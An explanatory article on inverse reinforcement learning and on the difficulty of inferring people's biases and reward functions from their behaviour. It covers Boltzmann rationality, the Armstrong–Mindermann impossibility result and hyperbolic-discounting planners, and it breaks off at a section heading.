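# Learning human biases and reward functions together from behaviour

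## How a reward function is inferred from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring what a person wants from what they do. The input is a record of behaviour, such as the routes a driver takes through a city. The output is a reward function, which gives each situation or action a number measuring how much the person values it. IRL reverses reinforcement learning, in which a programmer writes a reward function and a computer searches for behaviour that earns a high total. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell stated the problem formally in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Economists had been working on a closely related problem, dynamic discrete choice, since the 1980s. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Rawat and Rust find nearly the same equations in both fields.

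People's actions depend on how they choose as well as what they want, so inferring a reward function from behaviour requires a model of how they choose. Most inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) methods assume that people choose well apart from random mistakes. But people also make systematic mistakes, such as putting off unpleasant work or misjudging how long a job will take. For about a decade, researchers have tried to infer these patterns and the reward function together from the same behaviour. This is difficult because an odd action can always be explained by either an unusual preference or a mistake. Much of the research concerns how far data can distinguish between these explanations and how much researchers have to assume.

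### States, actions and rewards

IRL usually describes a person's situation as a Markov decision process. This consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function R(s, a), and a rule for adding up rewards over time. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. *Model Misspecification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Steinhardt and Evans, 2017) gives the example of a car. The states are its possible positions and orientations, the actions are the signals to its controls, and the transition probabilities describe how the car responds. Everything except the reward function makes up the world model.

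A policy is the rule, possibly random, by which someone picks an action in each state. The demonstrator is the person or simulated agent whose behaviour the researcher observes. To get from rewards to a policy one needs the long-run value of each action, written Q:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[ max Q(s′, a′) ]

The Q-value of an action in a state is the immediate reward plus the value of acting optimally from then on, averaged over the possible next states s′ and multiplied by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. An optimal policy takes the action with the highest Q-value in every state.

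*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, uses a navigation example to explain why one would infer a reward function instead of copying the expert's policy. The expert supplies example routes across a city. A policy copied from them gives little guidance at a junction the expert never crossed, but a reward function over the features of a route can score roads nobody demonstrated. Google Maps researchers took this approach in the largest published use that Rawat and Rust know of. They fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, and the routes it recommended improved on the old ones by 16–24% on the researchers' measure of route quality.

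### The planner

A planner is a function that takes a reward function and a world model and returns a policy. The term comes from *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017), where the planner contains all of a person's rationality and biases. Two people who want the same things can behave differently if their planners differ.

With a planner in hand, IRL is a search. The algorithm proposes a reward function, runs the planner on it, compares the resulting policy with the demonstrator's actions, adjusts the reward function and repeats. In the Bayesian version the comparison is a probability calculation:

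P(R | actions) ∝ P(R) × P(a₁ | s₁, R) × P(a₂ | s₂, R) × …

P(R) is the plausibility of a reward function before any data, and the planner determines every other term on the right-hand side. The same actions therefore support different rewards if the planner changes.

*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) describes IRL as assuming that behaviour is optimal, apart from some decision noise, with respect to the true dynamics of the task. The standard planner therefore represents a demonstrator who plans well and has correct beliefs about how the world works.

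Even a correct planner leaves some ambiguity. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits any demonstrator who optimises. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) notes that exact knowledge of the policy does not determine a unique reward under any of the usual models of behaviour. The reward function is therefore not identifiable, even with unlimited data. This older problem is fairly tractable. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues that watching the same agent in two environments with sufficiently different dynamics determines the reward up to a constant, provided the planner is known.

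### Boltzmann rationality

A strictly optimal planner is useless on real data, because a single slip has probability zero under it. The usual repair is Boltzmann rationality, also called softmax or noisy rationality:

P(a | s) ∝ exp(α Q(s, a))

Better actions are more likely, and α sets how much more. At α = 0 the person picks at random, and as α grows towards infinity the person always takes the best action. Suppose there are two options whose values differ by 1. With α = 0.1 the person takes the better one 52% of the time, with α = 1 the figure is 73%, and with α = 5 it is 99.3%. Taking logarithms gives the form that is most useful for inference:

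ln [ P(a | s) / P(b | s) ] = α (Q(s, a) − Q(s, b))

The log-odds of two choices reveal the difference in their values, multiplied by α.

Rawat and Rust set out two derivations of the formula. In the economists' derivation, the person always takes the best action, but part of its value is a temporary shock that the person can see but the researcher cannot. If the shocks follow a bell-like distribution called the Gumbel, the choices look random to the researcher, in exactly the Boltzmann proportions. In the machine-learning derivation, the person gets a bonus for keeping the policy random. Both derivations also change Q slightly to account for the randomness of later choices. They differ on whether a low-value choice is a mistake, which it never is in the economists' derivation. Other distributions of shocks give other formulas, so *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) treats Boltzmann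 rationality as one of several plausible models of noisy choice.

Choices alone cannot reveal α, because doubling every reward and halving α leaves all the probabilities unchanged. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) therefore says that estimating α requires a calibration task with a known reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that if the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational, the inferred reward ranks policies in the right order even when α is wrong. But *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found that setting α too high is especially harmful. The two results are compatible because the proof assumes complete knowledge of the demonstrator's policy. With only a few choices, setting α too high makes each slip count as strong evidence about what the person wants.

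### Random error and systematic bias

The Boltzmann formula treats each error as independent of the others, so errors average out as data accumulates and the estimate gets closer to the truth. A bias is a systematic departure from maximising expected reward, so the same error recurs whenever the same situation does. More data then makes the researcher more confident in a wrong answer. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, mention someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A noisy-rational model can explain one cigarette as a random error, but after a thousand it has to infer that the person values smoking. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, attribute the problem to treating choices as independent, and instead model whole policies so that a person's errors can be correlated over time.

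Inferring what someone wants also depends on knowing the direction of their errors. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and finishes late. The student may have underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. Anyone who knows about the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long tasks take, will pick the first explanation. A noisy-rational model gives no reason to prefer that explanation, because it treats errors as noise with no direction.

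### A donut and a café

A calculation simplified from a case in Evans and colleagues shows how much the inferred reward can depend on the planner. Someone choosing between a donut and a café meal picks the donut two times in three. Let α = 1 and the donut be worth 2.

The odds of choosing the donut over the café are 2 to 1, so the donut's value is higher by the log-odds, ln 2 = 0.69. If the person is an unbiased planner, value and reward are the same here, so the café's reward is 2 − 0.69 = 1.31, compared with 2 for the donut, and the person prefers donuts.

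Now suppose that the café's reward arrives one step later than the donut's, and that the person's planner uses hyperbolic discounting, which multiplies a reward delayed by one step by 1/(1 + k), with k = 1. The person's choices have not changed, so the café's value at the moment of choice is still 1.31. That value is half the café's reward, so the reward is 2.61. Under these assumptions, the person prefers the café but keeps giving in to donuts.

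Other settings give other answers. The table shows the café's inferred reward, (1 + k)(2 − 0.69/α), against the donut's 2.

| | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bias (k = 0) | 0.61 | 1.31 | 1.65 |
| Discounting (k = 1) | 1.23 | 2.61 | 3.31 |

Every cell predicts the donut in exactly two-thirds of choices, so observing more choices of this kind would never favour one cell over another. Which option has the higher inferred reward can also depend on the donut's assumed value of 2. An unbiased planner responds only to the difference between the rewards, so the donut comes out ahead whatever value one starts from. With discounting at α = 1, the café comes out ahead only if the donut is worth more than 1.39. Calling the discount a bias is a further assumption, since one could equally say that this person cares less about things that come later.

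Evans and colleagues had slightly richer data, because their model also used the path the person walked. In the one episode out of three that ended at the café, the person took a longer route that avoided a donut shop. Their model gave a probability of only 0.59 that the person preferred the café. A model without time inconsistency inferred that the person preferred the donut, and could explain the detour only as noise.

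### Assuming, fitting or learning the planner

The simplest way to get a planner is to assume one. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) lists the most common choices as optimality, Boltzmann rationality and causal entropy maximisation, which is closely related to Boltzmann rationality. Boltzmann rationality, usually with a fixed α, is also standard when training language models on human comparisons, according to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026). One can also assume a specific bias, as in the donut calculation, which assumed k = 1. A fixed planner needs little data, but it may be misspecified, meaning that it doesn't match the real planner. For example, Shah and colleagues point out that assuming a hyperbolic-discounting model of the graduate student might lead one to conclude that the student enjoys writing through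 the night.

A researcher can instead assume a family of planners and fit its parameters. Evans and colleagues jointly infer rewards, beliefs, the discount rate k, α and the type of planner, with a prior over each. *Human irrationality* (2021) builds a broad range of biases by altering one part of the equation for Q at a time. For example, distorting the rewards gives loss aversion, and changing the weight on future value gives short-sightedness. Fitting works when the data include situations in which planners in the family behave differently. If the donut eater is asked to commit now to a choice for one step later, both delays grow by one. The unbiased planner at α = 1 still predicts the donut 67% of the time, while the discounting planner predicts it 53% of the time. That difference would distinguish the two planners, but it would not help if the person's real bias lay outside the family.

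The most ambitious option is to learn the planner itself. Shah and colleagues trained a neural network on demonstrations to act as the planner, taking a world model and a reward function as input and outputting a policy. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that if the planner is unrestricted, any reward function can account for any policy, so this approach still needs some assumptions. Shah and colleagues assumed that a demonstrator plans in the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed either that the demonstrator is close to optimal or that the researcher already knows the reward function for some tasks.

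### Predicting actions and recovering rewards

Predictive accuracy is the wrong test of these options if the aim is to learn what someone wants. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a person who spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person simply enjoys boring tasks correctly predicts about 99% of the actions. A model that includes the goal but gets some details wrong could easily predict fewer of them correctly.

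A reward function can predict a person's behaviour perfectly without capturing what the person wants. Rawat and Rust point out that setting the reward of each action to the logarithm of its observed probability reproduces a Boltzmann-rational person's behaviour exactly. This rewards people for doing whatever they already do. If a driver usually turns left at a junction, the reward is attached to the turn itself and stays there even after the road beyond has closed.

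Shah and colleagues measured the two things separately, using simulated demonstrators in small grid mazes. For reward recovery, they planned optimally with the inferred reward and recorded how much of the maximum true reward this earned. For prediction, they moved the walls and checked how often the learned planner and reward together matched the demonstrator's next action. When the demonstrator was optimal, the results were:

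| Method | True reward earned | Actions predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Planner and reward learned together from scratch | 2.6% | 72.4% |
| Exact (softened) planner assumed | 98.1% | 25.7% |

The method that predicted behaviour best recovered almost nothing of the reward. This can happen because predictions depend on the planner and the reward together, so errors in one can cancel errors in the other. For example, a planner that *minimises* reward acts exactly like an optimal agent if the sign of the reward function is also flipped. The 25.7% figure understates performance, since many states in these mazes have several equally good actions and a correct planner may pick a different one. Even so, choosing between the two methods on predictive accuracy would have selected the one that was worse at recovering the reward.

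Shah and colleagues could fill in the first column only because they had written the demonstrators' reward functions themselves. Nobody has a real person's true reward function to compare against, so researchers need a substitute. Evans and colleagues used other people's judgements of what the person in each episode preferred.

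## Why behaviour alone cannot separate bias from preference

In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano asks whether knowing everything a person would do in every situation is enough to work out what the person wants. He imagines a lookup table that lists the person's action after any sequence of observations, and a computer with unlimited speed and memory. The task is to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano calls this the easy version of goal inference because it puts no limit on data or computing power, but he considers it wide open.

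A machine that copies the table acts exactly as well as the person, mistakes included. Doing better requires a model of the person's mistakes to identify which parts of the behaviour to discard. Christiano therefore calls the error model "the main affair". Training for predictive accuracy can't produce this model, because the table already predicts perfectly. He also doubts that anyone could write it by hand. Human decisions come from a complicated mix of processes shaped by evolution, and describing how they depart from the rational pursuit of fixed goals may be as hard as describing human behaviour in full. Simple error models work for narrow tasks like driving between two points, where people are roughly rational, but Christiano expects them to fail for tasks like designing a city or running a company.

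Christiano argued that it is hard to separate a person's biases from their preferences using behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that it is impossible unless the researcher makes assumptions about the planner or the reward function.

### Any reward function fits any behaviour

Their setting gives the researcher as much information as Christiano's does. The researcher knows the environment and the person's complete policy π, which is deterministic for simplicity. A planner p and a reward function R are compatible with the behaviour if p(R) = π. The researcher must pick the right pair from the compatible ones.

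**Theorem 1.** For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.

*Proof.* Let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Then p(R) = π.

Armstrong and Mindermann call this proof trivial. Its planner is absurd as a description of a person, but no observation rules it out. The problem doesn't depend on that one planner, as a small example shows. In a single state, a person can smoke or refrain, and they smoke. There are only two possible reward functions, one that favours smoking and one that favours refraining. A planner maps each reward function to an action, so there are four possible planners: one does what the person prefers, one does the opposite, one always smokes and one always refrains. Combining the planners with the reward functions gives eight pairs. Four of them predict smoking, and in two of those four the person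 would prefer to refrain. A researcher who initially treats all eight pairs as equally likely, then sees the person smoke, still puts the chance that they prefer smoking at 50%.

The same holds for larger problems. With N possible policies and M possible reward functions, there are Nᴹ possible planners, and Nᴹ⁻¹ of them map any given reward function to the observed policy. The observed policy therefore has the same probability, 1/N, under every reward function, so observing it doesn't help identify the correct one.

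Weighting all planners equally is itself an assumption, and a different weighting would give a different answer. In Armstrong and Mindermann's notation, the probability of the behaviour given a reward function is

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p)

where the sum runs over planners. The left-hand side has no value until someone supplies P(p), the prior probability of each planner. They see this as an instance of David Hume's point that no set of facts about what is the case implies what ought to be.

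### Three degenerate explanations

Three of the compatible pairs, which Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate, matter especially because anyone can build them mechanically from the behaviour. The table shows these three for a smoker who says they want to quit, alongside the explanation most people would find reasonable.

| Explanation | Reward for smoking | Reward for refraining | How the planner chooses |
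|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent planner, zero reward | 0 | 0 | Smokes whatever the rewards are |
| Greedy planner, reward for the observed action | 1 | 0 | Takes the highest immediate reward |
| Anti-greedy planner, same reward negated | −1 | 0 | Takes the lowest immediate reward |
| Reasonable explanation | 0 | 1 | Gives in to cravings |

All four pairs predict smoking, but they differ in what a helpful machine should do. Under the first it should do nothing, and under the second it should supply cigarettes. The anti-greedy pair happens to agree with the smoker's own account, since it gives refraining the higher reward. But it covers the person's whole policy, so it also implies that they dislike drinking when thirsty and looking before they cross the road, and do these things only because they always pick the worst option.

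The smoker's statement doesn't show whether smoking is a bias or a preference, because talking is behaviour too. The greedy pair accounts for it with a reward of 1 for saying the words "I want to quit". To treat the sentence as evidence about the reward function, a researcher has to assume something about when people report their wishes accurately. Armstrong and Mindermann caution that people's judgements of their own values shift with something as trivial as the order of the questions, and that people are partly blind to their own biases.

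### The cost of acting on a wrong reward function

Being unable to identify the reward function would matter little if some course of action were safe under all the candidates. To show that none is, Armstrong and Mindermann use regret, the reward that a policy loses compared with the best possible policy:

Reg(π, R) = V*(R) − V(π, R)

The regret of a policy π under a reward function R is V*(R) − V(π, R), where V(π, R) is the total reward that π earns under R and V*(R) is the most that any policy could earn. A theorem that Everitt and colleagues proved in work on corrupted reward signals applies here. Whatever policy a machine adopts, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret possible in that environment.

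To prove this, let D be the largest possible regret, and suppose a policy π′ has that regret under reward function R. The best policy for R then earns D more than π′, and the machine's policy earns an amount between the two. Under R, the machine's regret is the gap between its policy and the best one. If every reward changes sign, its regret is at least the gap between its policy and π′. The two gaps add up to D, so the machine's regret is at least D/2 in one of the two cases.

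If rewards in the smoking example range from −1 to 1, a machine that decides for the person can lose up to 2 by choosing wrongly. If it tosses a coin instead, its expected loss is at most 1. Watching the person smoke lowers neither limit, because every reward function is still possible afterwards (Theorem 1).

### Why more environments do not help

Watching someone in different environments helps when the planner is known, but not when it is unrestricted. Suppose the researcher also watches the smoker in a city where cigarettes cost twice as much, and in a house that has none. Each new environment adds entries to the policy, and the indifferent planner reproduces them as easily as the old ones. Requiring one planner for all environments doesn't exclude the indifferent planner, because a single function can contain a separate rule for each environment. The requirement helps only with further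 limits on the planner, such as the two assumptions Shah and colleagues add.

Even a tight restriction on the planner can leave the ambiguity in place if the researcher can't see what the person experiences. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, study a user who repeatedly picks among options with unknown success rates. The planner is almost completely fixed. The user updates beliefs by Bayes' rule, draws a plausible success rate for each option from those beliefs, and takes the option with the highest draw. The only possible bias is in perception: the user sees a success as a success with probability u, and mistakes a failure for a success with probability v. An option whose true success rate is μ then appears to succeed at the rate

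ν = uμ + v(1 − μ)

For example, with u = 1 and v = 0.5, an option that really succeeds 30% of the time seems to succeed 65% of the time. An unbiased user who starts with the same beliefs, and whose option really does succeed 65% of the time, produces every sequence of choices with the same probability as the biased user. An observer who sees only the choices therefore cannot tell which user made them. The proof covers fixed misperceptions. Biechy and colleagues leave open whether choices alone can reveal confirmation bias, in which the distortion depends on what the user already believes. Econometricians have proved similar non-identification results about how people discount the future.

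These cases share a simple logic. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) considers two possible worlds that produce the same records but call for different actions. If a procedure that uses only the records picks the right action for one world with probability q, it picks the right action for the other with probability at most 1 − q. It must therefore fail at least half the time in at least one of the worlds, however long the records are. Reliable statements of preference, interventions, or justified limits on which worlds are possible can all help determine which world is the actual one.

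### Why simplicity does not help

Scientists constantly face data that fit endlessly many explanations, and they usually prefer the simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this preference does not rule out the planner in the proof of Theorem 1, even though that planner looks contrived enough that it should.

They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the object. Start with the simplest pair compatible with the behaviour, whatever it is. Running its planner on its reward function produces the policy π, so a program for the pair is almost a program for the policy. A few extra lines turn that into any of the degenerate pairs. The indifferent planner is the policy plus an instruction to ignore the reward function. The greedy pair's reward function is the policy plus a rule that pays 1 when an action matches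 it and 0 otherwise. The anti-greedy pair adds two minus signs. If the extra lines cost at most c bits, then

K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(simplest compatible pair) + c

This is their Proposition 7. Proposition 8 applies the same reasoning to the true pair of planner and reward function. Reversing the signs of both leaves the behaviour unchanged and the length nearly unchanged, so a person's reward function and its exact opposite are about equally simple.

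Both propositions depend on the programming language, because program length does. Someone could rig a language so that the true pair is the single symbol 0 and every other pair takes millions of characters. To exclude this, Armstrong and Mindermann call a language c-reasonable if the conversions above never lengthen a program by more than c bits. Most ordinary languages should be c-reasonable for a small c, since picking the best action takes only a loop and a comparison. But deciding how small c has to be relies on intuition, and specialists in algorithmic information theory have no agreed definition of a reasonable language.

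Other measures of simplicity have the same problem. Penalising slow programs as well as long ones does not rule out the indifferent planner, which runs as fast as the policy itself. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function fails because one half of every degenerate pair is trivial. Requiring both halves to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but it would still allow a hybrid that uses the indifferent planner in some situations and the greedy one in the rest.

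### What is proved and what is argued

The propositions show that degenerate pairs are close to the minimum length, but not how far the true pair is from that minimum. This distance matters because a standard simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for each additional bit. If the true pair were the shortest and a degenerate pair needed 10 more bits, the prior would favour the true pair by 1,024 to 1.

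Armstrong and Mindermann fill this gap with Conjecture 9, which holds that any pair people would find reasonable is much longer than the minimum. They support it qualitatively. A formal version would require a definition of "reasonable", which they point out would come close to solving the whole problem.

Their main argument is that a reasonable pair contains more detail than the degenerate pairs do. In one anchoring experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full description of the planner must specify how strong this effect is for each person and product, including why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate pairs contain no such detail. With the indifferent and greedy planners, for instance, the person never makes a mistake. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022)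 expresses the argument in terms of information entropy as H(R, p) > H(π), meaning that the reasonable pair contains more information than the policy.

They also argue that which pair seems reasonable depends on who is judging. In a 1984 study, American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In a 1974 study, people disagreed about the rational answer to the Allais paradox, a choice between gambles in which many people violate expected utility theory. Some changed their minds after hearing the case for the other side. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour and have not found one.

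These arguments are weaker than the propositions. Human behaviour is also enormously detailed, and the true pair should be compared with the shortest program that generates that behaviour. If the brain produces behaviour by applying something like a planner to something like a reward function, the shortest program might do so too, and the true pair would then be close to the minimum. The entropy inequality doesn't rule this out, because any pair that determines the policy carries at least as much information as the policy. A long history of failure isn't decisive either, since physicists have no complete theory of nature and still rely on simplicity to choose between theories. But Conjecture 9 fails only if some short program can work out the size of every bias from a person's behaviour, and nobody has come close to writing one.

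Proposition 8 is better supported because it doesn't need the conjecture. Even if the true pair were nearly the shortest, its mirror image would be about as short. Their lengths might differ by a few bits, but which was shorter would depend on details of the programming language unrelated to the person.

### How much a weak assumption achieves

The theorem rules out inference with no assumptions about the planner. It leaves open how strong the assumptions have to be, and the smoking example suggests that a little goes some way. Give the four planners different prior probabilities: r for the one that does what the person prefers, a for the one that does the opposite, and s for the one that always smokes. If both reward functions start out equally likely, then after the researcher sees the person smoke,

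P(prefers smoking) = (r + s) / (r + a + 2s)

This equals one half when r = a and exceeds one half when r > a. With r = 0.7 and 0.1 for each of the other planners, it is 80%. This shift assumes only that people are more likely to pursue their preferences than to thwart them. A commenter on one of Armstrong's posts makes this objection in general terms, arguing that if human values are simple and people are fairly good at fulfilling them, behaviour does reveal something about those values.

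For this smoker, though, the assumption wrongly makes smoking look like a preference, and correcting that takes another assumption. Suppose that people who would rather refrain say they want to quit 90% of the time, and people who prefer smoking say so 10% of the time. If the smoker says it, the researcher would lower the chance that they prefer smoking from 80% to 31%. If both groups say it equally often, perhaps to please their doctors, the chance stays at 80%. The researcher cannot work out which of these rates to use from the smoking alone.

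In *Inverse Decision Modeling*, Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021) build a method on this middle ground. They accept that inference is impossible without some assumptions, but argue that these can be much weaker than perfect optimality. Their framework splits the quantities that describe a decision-maker into a normative part, which the researcher fixes in advance, and a descriptive part, which the researcher estimates from the data. One researcher might fix the reward function and estimate how biased a doctor's beliefs are, and another might do the reverse. The theorem doesn't rule out a method like this, but the answers depend on how the researcher chooses the split, which the data don't determine.

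The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy disputes the result more directly. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) proposes scoring each candidate goal by how well the behaviour achieves it, minus the length of the goal's description. A short goal that the behaviour achieves very well, such as winning at chess, gets a high score. This deals with the greedy pair, whose reward function scores badly because describing it takes about as long as describing the behaviour. But the proposal avoids the other two degenerate pairs by assuming that the person pursues the goal competently, which is the kind of assumption about the planner that Armstrong and Mindermann say is necessary.

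Kosoy conjectured that a perfectly rational agent's behaviour determines its goal almost uniquely. According to a later note on the page, the conjecture is false as stated, though other versions might be true. Kosoy concedes that exact inference is probably possible only as the agent approaches perfect rationality, where it would have no biases left to correct.

### How people manage it

People work out each other's wishes and mistakes all the time, although an impossibility theorem seems to rule this out. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (2023) tested this ability in a small task. Participants inferred whether a pink or a yellow goal was worth more to someone who, in some scenarios, didn't understand a feature of the environment called notches. When the person understood notches, 98–99% of participants inferred the rewards correctly. When the person didn't, 98% were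 right in one scenario and 70% in the other, still well above chance. The participants clearly didn't assume that behaviour directly revealed preferences, but they had only one possible misunderstanding to allow for, which is much easier than allowing for the full range of human error.

Armstrong and Mindermann answer that the theorem applies to human observers too. If people reach similar conclusions about each other, they must share assumptions that they didn't learn from behaviour alone. The paper calls these normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational. In *Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning*, Armstrong attributes the similarity to evolution, which gave people much the same instincts for interpreting one another.

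Armstrong illustrates this with a company that trains a classifier to remove clickbait, meaning posts that people are likely to click on but wouldn't ultimately want to see. The programmers choose the first examples, label the doubtful cases and audit the results, relying at each step on their own sense of what readers want. Programmers who build a dog detector also label examples, but whether a photo shows a dog doesn't depend on anybody's preferences. He thinks it is valid for programmers to use their own assumptions, and perhaps the only practical option for now. The risk is that they mistake these assumptions for facts. A change that feels like fixing a bug may add another assumption, and the classifier may misclassify posts for users whose assumptions differ.

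Normative assumptions can also draw on evidence other than behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who holds a very strong hand against a confident opponent, Bob, and decides to call. She may want the money and judge from the cards that she will win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and judge from his confidence that he has the better hand. The two reward functions are exact opposites, but both lead her to call. If Alice were a computer program, her code could show which explanation is right. One version would estimate her chances from the cards and call when they are good, and the other would estimate them from Bob's manner and call when they are bad. Even then, the reader would have to assume that a variable labelled as her chance of winning represents that chance. With a human brain, somebody would first have to work out what its internal signals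 mean.

There may be no single true pair of biases and reward function to find. Christiano suspects cognitive science will conclude that what a person really wants was never well defined. In *Preferences as an instinctive stance*, Armstrong compares the way people attribute preferences with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, in which an observer treats something as a rational agent in order to predict it. But people attribute preferences in order to satisfy them. On this view, what counts as a person's preferences depends partly on normative assumptions, so two researchers with different assumptions could disagree without either being wrong about the person.

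Nobody knows how many such assumptions a working system would need. In *Other versions of no free lunch in value learning*, Armstrong guesses that a few would be enough, because people produce so much data that a system with the right starting assumptions could learn the rest. He adds that it may still need more than some optimists believe.

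## Inferring time-inconsistent planning and preferences together

Time inconsistency, the habit of making plans and later abandoning them, is a good test case for the guess that a few assumptions are enough to learn biases and rewards together. Economists and psychologists have studied it for decades and have a formula for it with one adjustable number. Evans and colleagues built a planner around that formula and used it to infer a person's rewards, beliefs and strength of bias together from drawings of someone walking to lunch.

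### Hyperbolic discounting

A hyperbolic discounter offered $100 now or $110 tomorrow takes the $100. The same person prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, even though the extra wait is still one day. When day 30 arrives, they face the first choice again and take the $100.

The donut calculation applied hyperbolic discounting to a delay of one step. For a reward that is d days away, the factor is

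1 / (1 + kd)

where k sets the strength of the discounting. With k = 1, the $110 tomorrow is worth only $55 today. From 30 days away, the $100 is worth $3.23 and the $110 is worth $3.44. The preference flips when the earlier payment is nine days off.

Exponential discounting, the usual assumption in IRL, multiplies a reward by the same factor γ for each day of delay. The later payment is always worth 1.1γ times the earlier one, however far away the two payments are, so the person never changes their mind. According to *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), exponential discounting is the only kind with this property, a result that goes back to the 1950s.

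Unpleasant tasks produce the same reversal. O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), imagine a choice between seven hours of unpleasant work on April 1 and eight hours on April 15. In February, nearly everyone would pick the seven hours, but on the morning of April 1, most people would put the work off.

### Naive and sophisticated planners

The discount curve specifies how much a person values each reward at each moment, but not whether they foresee that their preferences will change. Foreseeing the change affects what they do beforehand. O'Donoghue and Rabin distinguish sophisticated people, who foresee their future self-control problems, from naive people, who expect to keep wanting what they want now.

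Skalse and Abate illustrate the difference with a person deciding whether to join a gym. Buying a membership has a reward of −1. Exercising, one step later, has a reward of −16, and enjoying the benefits, one step after that, has a reward of 30. The person can also go home at either of the first two steps, for a reward of 0. With k = 1, the full plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 from the start, so it looks better than going home. Once the person is at the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home looks better.

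A naive person buys the membership and never uses it, while a sophisticated person knows they wouldn't use it and doesn't buy it. Both have the same reward function and the same k, and neither ever exercises.

### The term in which they differ

Evans and colleagues start from a Boltzmann-rational planner and add a delay d, which counts how many steps ahead of the present an imagined action lies. Their formulas, with R for the reward function, are

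P(a | s, d) ∝ exp(α · EU(s, d, a))

EU(s, d, a) = R(s, a) / (1 + kd) + E[ EU(s′, d + 1, a′) ]

EU is the expected value of an action as the person sees it now. The first term is the action's own reward, discounted for its delay. The second is the value of everything that follows, averaged over the next state s′ and the next action a′. To compute this average, the planner has to predict which action it will take next:

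Naive: a′ is drawn from P(· | s′, d + 1)

Sophisticated: a′ is drawn from P(· | s′, 0)

The naive and sophisticated planners differ only in how they predict their future choices. The naive planner assumes that its future self will use today's discounts, in which the next step is already one step away, while the sophisticated planner assumes that its future self will count delay from zero again. Only the sophisticated prediction is correct, because real choices always use d = 0.

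Both planners value the outcome from today's standpoint. The sophisticated planner knows how tomorrow's self will choose but doesn't adopt tomorrow's values. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (2016) makes the same point about a task that someone can put off for a day. A sophisticated person knows that tomorrow's effort will feel worse when tomorrow comes, but doesn't weigh that extra discomfort when deciding today.

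The gym shows the recursion at work. To keep the arithmetic simple, the table leaves out random error.

| Step in the calculation | Naive | Sophisticated |
|---|---|---|
| Delay used to predict the choice at the gym | 1 | 0 |
| Value of exercising in that prediction | −16/2 + 30/3 = 2 | −16 + 30/2 = −1 |
| Predicted choice at the gym | Exercise | Go home |
| Value of buying a membership now | −1 + 2 = 1 | −1 + 0 = −1 |
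| Actual choice now | Buy | Go home |

If k = 0, the delay has no effect and the two planners make the same choices. A researcher can therefore learn a person's planner type only if the person discounts, and only from choices that depend on what the person expects to do later.

### Inferring everything at once

Evans and colleagues describe a person by five components:

θ = (p(s), R, Y, k, α)

Here p(s) is the person's initial belief about the state of the world, R is the reward function, k is the strength of discounting, and α is the noise parameter. Y is the planner type, which is unbiased, naive or sophisticated. Bayesian inference then works as it did for R alone, with θ in place of R.

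The prior treats the components as independent and gives each a uniform distribution over a bounded range. The computer divides the continuous ranges into a grid, runs the planner for every combination of grid values, and scores each combination by the probability it gives to the observed actions. The result is exact for the grid but takes a lot of computation. Ten values each for two rewards, one belief, k and α make 100,000 combinations per planner type, and each further unknown multiplies that by ten.

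Evans and colleagues wrote their planners in WebPPL, a programming language that inverts such models automatically. A researcher can add another bias by changing the few lines that describe how the person plans, without changing the inference procedure.

How much a single episode reveals about a person's type depends heavily on how noisy their choices are. Suppose the researcher already knows the gym rewards and k = 1, and sees someone buy a membership and then go home. At α = 1, the naive planner buys with probability 0.68 and the sophisticated one with probability 0.39, so the purchase favours the naive planner by less than 2 to 1. At α = 5, it favours the naive planner by about 140 to 1. Going home afterwards doesn't help distinguish the two planners, because they behave identically at the gym. When α is also unknown, the researcher's conclusion about the person's type therefore depends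 partly on how much noise the researcher expected beforehand.

### Two walks to lunch

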